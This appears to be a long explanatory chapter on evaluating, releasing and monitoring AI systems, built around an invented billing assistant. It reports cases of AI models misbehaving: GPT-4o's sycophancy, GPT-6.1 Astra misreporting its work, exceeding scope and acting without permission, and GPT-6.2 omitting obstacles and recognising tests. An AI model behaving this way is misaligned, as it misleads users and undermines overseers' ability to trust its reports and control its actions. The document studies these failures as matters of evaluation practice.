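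OpenAI has published thresholds of this kind for dangerous capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the "Critical" level for cybersecurity comes from a framework dated April 2025, well before OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level in September 2026. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework also sets the response in advance. OpenAI must have safeguards during development and halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

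A written threshold still leaves room for judgement. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI used expert assessments as well as automated benchmarks to judge Astra. But the threshold does stop the company from deciding, after seeing a capable model, that such capabilities need no special safeguards.

Organisations that set thresholds in advance can still choose ones that are easy to meet. US federal agencies have had to set performance goals since 1993, and Ho and colleagues cite critics who found that agencies learned to pick goals they could reliably achieve. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo was above target on every measure, including uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none of the measures covered its accuracy or false alarms. Similarly, if a scorecard for the billing assistant tracked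 only response times and customer ratings, the assistant could meet every target while giving wrong advice about entitlements.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In spring 2025 OpenAI had to weigh favourable measurements against the doubts of a few experts. It was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence it held:

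- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In small trials that compared versions of the model, users seemed to like the new one.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No release test measured sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

OpenAI gave most weight to the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback to the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

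The user trials were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update was trained with a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trials relied partly on the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to win approval, high approval in a trial does not show that its answers are good for people. The experts' unease was vague, but it concerned a property that nobody had measured.

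A short delay to test for sycophancy would therefore have been valuable, since a bad result would have stopped the release. The stakes were also high, because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the outcome, and it does not report how often expert testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the case does not show that such doubts should always block a release.

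OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. The supplier could adopt a modest version of this rule. If an experienced hardship adviser says the assistant's replies seem wrong, someone should find out why before the release, even if the error count is within its limit.

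### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI again had a model that was better in some ways and worse in others, but this time it held back the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes gains in writing and in completing difficult tasks without help. The model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard.

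Internal tests showed that a new OpenAI model was worse than its predecessor at reporting honestly what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness. She says in the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users.

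OpenAI treated honesty and scope as limits, so the gains could not make up for these faults. That was probably right, because the faults make each other worse. A user can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions only if the agent does not conceal what it did.

OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the case harder to judge. The model came out on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes passages of OpenAI's safety report which say that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it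 was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this point. An outsider would need the pass mark and both models' scores to know whether OpenAI held both to the same standard, and Mint's report on the shelving gives neither. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These reviews may involve an internal advisory group, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they do not address Jackson's objection.

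An organisation deploying an AI system faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the manager whose budget depends on the £95,000 also decides whether the assistant has passed, the threshold gives customers little protection. The supplier could give the final decision to its head of customer complaints, who gains nothing from the release.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to handle calls, but it later had to reverse the decision. The bank had relied on the bot's apparent success in reducing calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

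In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised to the staff. It acknowledged that its original assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant, but it did not say that the bot had failed.

The number of staff a bank needs depends on how many calls the bot leaves for them, how long those calls last and whether demand is growing. The bot may well have answered thousands of calls, but if it took the simplest ones, those left for staff would take longer on average. Overtime and waiting times, which the bank already had access to, would have been better evidence for the decision than the number of calls the bot handled.

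The bank had also tied the number of calls the bot should take, which is easy to adjust, to staff cuts, which are hard to undo. The energy supplier could make the same mistake by dismissing advisers as soon as it automates routine queries. Its £4 saving is a forecast, so until the queue is shorter and overtime has fallen, it would be safer to leave vacancies unfilled or move advisers to hardship queries.

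### What the law requires of deployers

The EU AI Act places separate duties on those who develop AI systems and those who use them, whom it calls deployers. For "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

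Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) for AI that forms part of regulated products. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One covers AI that exploits people's economic vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

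The supplier bills in pounds, so the Act would affect it mainly if it also served customers in the EU. An assistant that only answers billing questions would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would. The Act sets no acceptable error rate for either, so an organisation that complies still has to choose its own threshold.

US federal agencies have more specific duties to test. Ho and colleagues describe two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before using "high-impact" AI, agencies must test the system in realistic conditions, write an impact assessment, and have an independent reviewer within the agency examine it. They must also monitor the system afterwards. Vendor contracts must allow for regular monitoring and independent evaluation. These rules bind agencies, not private companies, and a later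 administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

### Whether existing law already supports continuing evaluation

Ho and colleagues argue that US public law offers a firmer basis for evaluation than these memos do. They point to three bodies of law, all of which predate current AI systems:

- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, measure results against them with a balanced set of indicators, and explain shortfalls. An agency could apply this to every AI system it uses.
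- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to list the questions they need to answer and plan studies to answer them. Ho and colleagues want agencies to presume that high-impact AI is important enough for such a study, which could be a randomised trial.
- Procurement law lets agencies demand prototypes, test a first example before they commit to a full purchase, and require vendors to prove that quality is holding up.

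Together, these laws would support evaluation throughout a system's use, with the most demanding methods for the riskiest systems. The argument is convincing that agencies may evaluate AI in this way, but less convincing that they must. The Evidence Act lets agencies decide which programmes are significant enough to study, and most have not chosen AI. The Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affected people's rights in 2024, yet its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them.

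Money is the other obstacle, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. A legal power to evaluate achieves little if an agency has nobody to use it. The US Treasury has over 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. The central office that ran more than 120 evaluations for agencies no longer exists.

Ho and colleagues answer the objection that evaluation slows innovation by arguing that it makes vendors compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing, and so may speed up the spread of tools that work. They offer no measurements of this effect. For the billing assistant, whether more evaluation is worth the delay depends on the test. Checking the sorting step would take days and could prevent serious harm, while another month of testing on routine queries would mostly just delay deployment.

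Their most useful advice for private organisations concerns contracts. They describe a law school that nearly bought an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it, although the school had its own experts on AI governance. The school got the ban removed in last-minute negotiations, so the vendor may never have considered it essential. The supplier should check for similar terms before it signs, and ask for the right to test each new version, publish the results or share them with outside assessors, and see the vendor's own error analyses. Without those rights, it could have no lawful way to find out whether the assistant meets the threshold it has set.

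## Staged release, monitoring and the ageing of evidence

The energy supplier's calculation favours letting the billing assistant answer the 32,000 routine queries the supplier receives each month. (All the supplier's figures are invented.) If the supplier switched them all over on one day, a fault the tests had missed could reach thousands of customers before anyone noticed. A staged release exposes few people to the system at first, and more as the evidence improves.

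| Stage | What it adds | What it risks | What should stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the assistant answers live queries, but nobody acts on its replies | Error rates on current queries, with live account data | Staff time, and customers' data going to the vendor | Serious errors above the limit, or too many hardship queries that the sorting step misses |
| Limited release: a small share of customers receive its replies | Customers' reactions, and faults in the handover to staff | Harm to those customers | A preset number of serious errors, or a single disclosure of another customer's details |
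| Randomised comparison: chance decides who gets the assistant and who gets staff | The difference the assistant makes to outcomes | Harm to a larger group, and weeks of waiting | Outcomes worse than with staff by more than a preset margin |

### Shadow running

Hospitals call shadow running a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a system on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the software's outputs, so it could not delay treatment or lead them to trust it too much. The researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare a safety case.

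For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show what happens when people use the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that such a trial can assess accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish whether the software saves pathologists time. Nor would a silent trial tell the supplier anything about its £4 saving per reply.

Shadow running would still improve on the replay, because the queries are current and the supplier does not have to reconstruct old account balances. It also lets the supplier test the sorting step with little extra work. Advisers are already answering every query, so they can mark the ones that concern hardship and count how many of those the sorting step would have sent to the assistant. They should not see the assistant's replies while they work, because they might copy them.

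Silent trials have no agreed standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI in hospitals, found that researchers run and report them in widely varying ways. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory. Until there is a standard, buyers should ask which cases a vendor's silent trial included and who scored the outputs.

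### Limited release

Software engineers call a limited release a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if measured quality or user satisfaction falls. Two days may be long enough to notice replies that fail to load, but it is too short to detect the supplier's rarer faults reliably. If the assistant handled 5% of routine queries, it would send about 107 replies in two days. Even if 1.6% of its replies contained serious errors, the rate at which errors cancel out the savings, there would be an 18% chance of seeing none in that time.

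In a month, the assistant would send 1,600 replies. Advisers could check each one soon after it went out, which would take about 107 hours. At the replay's routine error rate of 0.42%, they would expect to find about 7 serious errors, and at 1.6%, about 26. The supplier could decide in advance to stop the assistant as soon as the count reached 14. This rule would stop an assistant with the lower rate about 1% of the time, and would fail to stop one with the higher rate about 0.5% of the time.

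*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop the release. At the supplier, that person could be the head of customer complaints. The same paper normally treats a version that engineers change during a limited release as a new candidate. If the vendor fixed a fault halfway through the month, the supplier should restart its count, because the earlier errors came from a different configuration.

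*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends reversing a release by restoring the whole configuration, not just the old model, because a model may depend on particular data and settings. Restoring the configuration does not undo what has already happened outside the system, such as a customer paying £80 too much because of a wrong reply. The supplier therefore needs a list of everyone who received a reply and a plan for contacting those whose replies were wrong. It should also record the exact versions, the dates, the number of replies, any alerts, and the reason for stopping.

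If the assistant could issue refunds, a limited release would be riskier. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests shadow running, or human approval of each action, for agents that can change records.

### Randomised comparison

A limited release can show how often the assistant makes errors, but not whether customers do better with it than with staff. Comparing this month's customers with last month's would be misleading if a price rise or a cold spell came in between. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions shift during such comparisons. Randomly assigning customers to the assistant or to staff over the same days avoids this problem because both groups experience the same price rise, though the result may not hold after the next price rise.

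The supplier should randomise customers, not queries, so that someone who writes three times gets the same service each time. It could count how many contact it again about the same bill within 30 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 customers in each group. It receives that many routine queries in about a week, but would then have to wait 30 days for the result. If the assistant shortens the queue for staff, customers in the staff group will get faster answers, and the comparison will understate the benefit.

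Nubank runs such tests on the versions that pass its simulations. Alcobaça and colleagues report that changing the model behind the bank's card-management agent raised the self-service rate by 8.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.0 to 9.7), while customer satisfaction did not change significantly. Measuring satisfaction matters because customers who give up also never reach a member of staff, so an organisation that looked only at self-service could mistake abandoned conversations for solved problems.

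### A study of an interviewing agent

Once the assistant answers all routine queries, the supplier needs to know how long its test results will remain a good guide to its performance. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined this question for an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. The agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work.

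Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They rated nine aspects of each interview, including interruptions, delays and sound quality. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine ratings into an index and expressed changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores vary between recordings.

The raw scores showed almost no progress, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second reviewer had joined in May, and he scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did. Zhang and Esposito separated the two effects with a simple model:

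score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + chance variation

If the stricter reviewer scores half of a batch, its average score falls by about 0.4 even when the agent has not changed. After correction for differences in the reviewers' strictness, reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The first reviewer scored some of every batch, and her scores alone show a similar rise, so the finding does not depend on the correction. The finding still assumes that the two reviewers' standards did not drift together.

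Adjusting all the stricter reviewer's scores by a single amount would not have corrected the difference, because he scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than his colleague on delays but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and he flagged critical failures less often. The reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The supplier's advisers will probably agree more often on a wrong balance, which they can look up, than on a confusing explanation. At least one adviser should score part of every batch, and two should score some of the same replies so that the supplier can measure the difference between them.

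The index also did not show a rise in the worst failures. The estimated share of interviews with a critical failure grew from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Around the time of an update in April, conversation structure improved while critical failures became more common. A fault that overwrote some recordings may account for part of the increase. The supplier should still report serious errors separately from any average score.

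### How fast the evidence aged

The longer a firm goes without a check, the less it knows about how well its system works. Zhang and Esposito model the uncertainty s weeks after a check as:

variance = P + q × s

P is the variance that remains just after the check, and q is the variance that drift adds each week. They estimate q from changes that the firm's records of its updates do not explain. The typical weekly change was 0.086 standard deviations, which makes q about 0.0074, and their results imply a P of about 0.003. The firm's largest update, in April, coincided with a change of 0.20 in the index. Uncertainty reaches that size when:

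s = (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After five weeks without a check, the firm could not have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

The agent's index moved in a few jumps rather than drifting steadily, and nothing in the firm's records explains one of them, in late May. Apart from that jump and the periods around the firm's three updates, Zhang and Esposito found no detectable drift. Other organisations therefore can't assume that their own evidence will stay valid for five weeks. The finding that a firm's own change log can be a poor guide to whether its system has changed does apply to them.

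### Whether evaluation caused the improvement

Candidates' requests for help were consistent with the reviewers' scores. Interview-related support tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview-related tickets stayed roughly flat, while the number of interviews nearly doubled between March and September.

This does not show that evaluating the agent made it better, because the firm evaluated it throughout and there is no period or group without evaluation to compare with. Engineers may have found the faults through their own tests. About 63% of code changes came within a week of a batch's results, but about 67% would have done so if the timing had been random, and the change log contains no reference to a reviewer's finding. The later interviews may also have differed in ways that affected the scores, because referrals supplied 79% of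 applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August.

Reviewers' overall impression of a test version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in early summer, and the faulty version never reached candidates. Evaluation may have helped, but nobody recorded whether the scores prompted the engineers to withdraw a change. The nine detailed ratings barely changed over the same period, which is a good reason to keep a question about overall impression on any scoring form. To measure the value of evaluation, a firm would have to record which finding led to each repair and deliberately vary how much it evaluates over time.

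Zhang and Esposito also calculate what the evaluation programme must achieve to pay for itself. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and in September the firm received 428 fewer interview-related tickets than it would have at the ratio in its first four weeks of records. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused 18% of that reduction. The calculation leaves out engineers' time, and the average reduction since June was much smaller.

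The study is a preliminary working paper about one agent. On micro1's *candidate experience* page, a business professor named Mark Esposito says he has worked with the firm. If he is the paper's co-author, readers should take that connection into account, although the paper openly states the limits of its data.

### How often to check

Zhang and Esposito begin their model with the claim that evaluation is worthless if nothing can be repaired. If the supplier could not correct, restrict or withdraw the assistant, monthly checks would only record the harm.

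An evaluation is also worth more when a firm can make fewer repairs. In one of the paper's examples, exactly one of two possible faults is real and causes a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make two repairs could fix both faults without an evaluation and gain 8. With an evaluation, it fixes only the real fault and gains 9, so the evaluation is worth 1. A firm that can make only one repair also gains 9 with an evaluation, but without one it has to guess which fault is real and gains 4 on average, so the evaluation is worth 5.

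For a firm that can act on its results, the model also gives the best interval between checks. If a check costs c and takes place every h weeks, the average weekly cost is:

c/h + kP + kqh/2

Here k is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty. The first term falls as checks become rarer. The last term rises, because the average age of the evidence is h/2 weeks. When checks are precise enough for P to stay roughly constant, the total is lowest when c/h² = kq/2, which gives:

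h = √(2c/(kq))

Suppose a check costs the supplier £2,000 and kq is £250 per week squared, so each extra week since the last check adds £250 to the weekly cost of relying on old results. The best interval is √(4,000/250) = √16, or four weeks.

| Weeks between checks | Cost of checks per week | Cost of ageing evidence per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2,000 | £125 | £2,125 |
| 2 | £1,000 | £250 | £1,250 |
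| 4 | £500 | £500 | £1,000 |
| 8 | £250 | £1,000 | £1,250 |
| 16 | £125 | £2,000 | £2,125 |

The supplier does not need to know the ideal checking frequency precisely, because checking twice or half as often raises the total by only 25%. This tolerance is useful because drift is hard to measure. In the interviewing study, the upper estimate of q was about 19 times the lower one, so the time between checks calculated from it could vary by a factor of more than four.

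The formula assumes steady drift, but the interviewing agent changed in jumps. So the supplier should add a check after any event that could cause a jump, such as a new tariff, a price rise or an update from the vendor.

### What to monitor

In NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, drawing on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. The table applies these categories to the billing assistant.

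| Category | Question | What the supplier could track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Serious errors in a random sample of replies |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Reply times and failed account look-ups |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Repeat contacts and abandoned conversations |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to obtain another customer's details |
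| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Replies that breach billing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Whether fewer eligible customers claim support |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants also had trouble detecting drift, partly because the correct answers needed to score a live system often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist.

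The report collects problems and opinions but does not test any monitoring method. It leaves open who should monitor and how often. An organisation that can estimate its own drift and costs could use the interval formula to decide how often to monitor.

### How operating data mislead

A live system produces plenty of data, but organisations usually collect them to run the service or satisfy a regulator. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the example of automated driving in the United States to show what goes wrong when people use such data to compare systems.

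Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The state's motor vehicle department does not intend the reports for comparing companies. The figures don't show whose cars are safer, because a cautious company may have its drivers take over often, while one that tests on quiet roads may rarely need them to. A separate federal order requires reports of certain crashes, but not of the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and several reports may describe the same crash.

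The supplier could make similar mistakes with complaints. Neither the number nor the rate of complaints gives a fair comparison between the assistant and the supplier's advisers, because the advisers handle harder cases and many wrong replies never lead to a complaint. Suppose that in one month the supplier receives 40 complaints about the assistant's 32,000 routine replies and 40 about the advisers' 8,000 hardship replies. The two would look equally good by number of complaints, but the assistant would look four times better by rate (0.125% against 0.5%).

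Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation contract, a written statement of what must be true before anyone uses operating data to compare systems. Each of its five requirements addresses one kind of mismatch.

| Mismatch | In automated driving | What the contract specifies | For the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | A disengagement is not a measure of danger | The property of interest, and an outcome that represents it | Serious errors that advisers confirm, not complaints |
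| Unknown exposure | Crash counts without mileage | The opportunities for the event to occur | The number of replies sent |
| Different domain | Different roads, weather and routes | The conditions that the claim covers | Routine queries, for the assistant and advisers alike |
| Different recording | Companies differ in what they learn about crashes | How people record and classify events | The same sampling and scoring rules for both |
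| Control of the data | The operator has the best data and an interest in the result | Access to data, choice of comparison, and independence | A scorer who doesn't know who wrote each reply |

The last row describes a dilemma in which the company that holds the data also has a stake in the result. A study of Waymo's driverless cars used the company's mileage data to compare crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Outsiders with only the public crash reports could not have made that comparison. Lin and colleagues recommend disclosing the methods and allowing independent replication where possible, which is more practical than rejecting all studies by operators.

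Theirs is a position paper with no new data, so it does not show that contracts prevent bad conclusions. Much of the proposal also resembles the testable claim that the supplier wrote before its tests. Its useful addition is the attention to exposure and recording, which the supplier has to arrange before the release because no later analysis can recover the denominator if nobody logged which queries went to the assistant.

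### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints are a poor measure of errors even when the supplier knows how many replies it sent. Zhang and Esposito's model of complaints amounts to:

complaints = replies × error rate × share of affected people who complain

At the replay's error rate, 32,000 routine replies a month would contain about 133 serious errors. If 10% of the affected customers complained, the supplier would receive about 13 complaints. If the error rate then doubled but only 5% complained, it would still receive about 13. The share who complain could fall because the complaints page has become harder to find, or because more of the errors favour customers.

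Satisfaction surveys have a different bias. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore automated surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Reports of incidents at other organisations are also unrepresentative. The participants thought that public incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that organisations have little incentive to disclose their own failures.

The supplier should read every complaint, because one may reveal a kind of error nobody had thought to test for. It also has to score a random sample of all replies, including those nobody complained about, to estimate how common errors are.

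### Changes behind a fixed model name

The interviewing firm used models with fixed version names, which should have kept new versions out until the firm chose to adopt them. When a vendor publicly launched a new version in April, the agent's index changed by only 0.02, so the launch seems to have had no effect. But a vendor can also change what it serves under the same name without announcing it. Zhang and Esposito list three possible causes of the changes they could not explain: an unannounced change of this kind, settings that the firm did not log, and a change in the candidates.

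The supplier can tell these causes apart more easily if it prepares in advance. It can run its regression set every week on frozen copies of the accounts, repeating each query several times because answers vary. If the results change when the supplier has changed nothing, the vendor has probably changed something. The supplier can also have its advisers rescore some old replies without seeing the original scores. If the new scores differ, the advisers' standards have changed. If the regression results and the advisers' scores are both steady but the live error rate still rises, the queries have probably changed.

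A contract can prevent some of the problem. The supplier should ask for a dated version that the vendor agrees not to change, and for notice before the vendor withdraws it.

### Correcting the earlier forecasts

Suppose that, after a month of full release, advisers score 1,000 randomly chosen routine replies and find 8 serious errors. This live rate of 0.8% is about twice the replay's 0.42%. The two results are compatible, because 0.8% lies within the replay's interval of 0.1% to 1.5%, but the supplier should now plan for errors that cost £2 a reply instead of £1. Routine queries still pass, because the live rate's 95% interval is 0.41% to 1.57% and its upper end is just below the 1.6% threshold.

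The supplier also has to correct its other forecasts. Suppose some customers phone after reading the assistant's reply, and the real saving is £3.10 instead of £4. The threshold falls to 1.24%, which is inside the interval for the error rate. The best estimate still favours the assistant by £1.10 a reply, but the result is now inconclusive, and under the supplier's pre-set rule that brings back staff review. Another 2,000 scored replies with the same error rate would lower the upper end of the interval to about 1.2%, below the threshold. If the supplier had updated only the error rate, it would have missed the problem and continued without staff review.

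Comparing forecasts with results can also improve the next forecast. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a log of changes to conversational AI. For each change, the log records the predicted effect and the effect measured in a live experiment, with the uncertainty of both. The researchers fix their method for converting test results into predictions before any user sees the new version. If the supplier's live error rate was about twice the replay's over several versions, the supplier could double the next replay's error rate to forecast the live one. A single comparison is too uncertain to justify this. For example, with 2 errors in the replay and 8 in the live sample, the true ratio could be from about 0.4 to 9.

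*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) reports a strong correlation between Nubank's simulated and live results, though this is the company's own account. Even an accurate log of releases contains results only for versions that did well enough in tests to go live, so it cannot show whether the supplier's tests wrongly reject good versions. Running a few rejected versions in shadow would reveal their error rates on live queries without exposing any customer to their replies.
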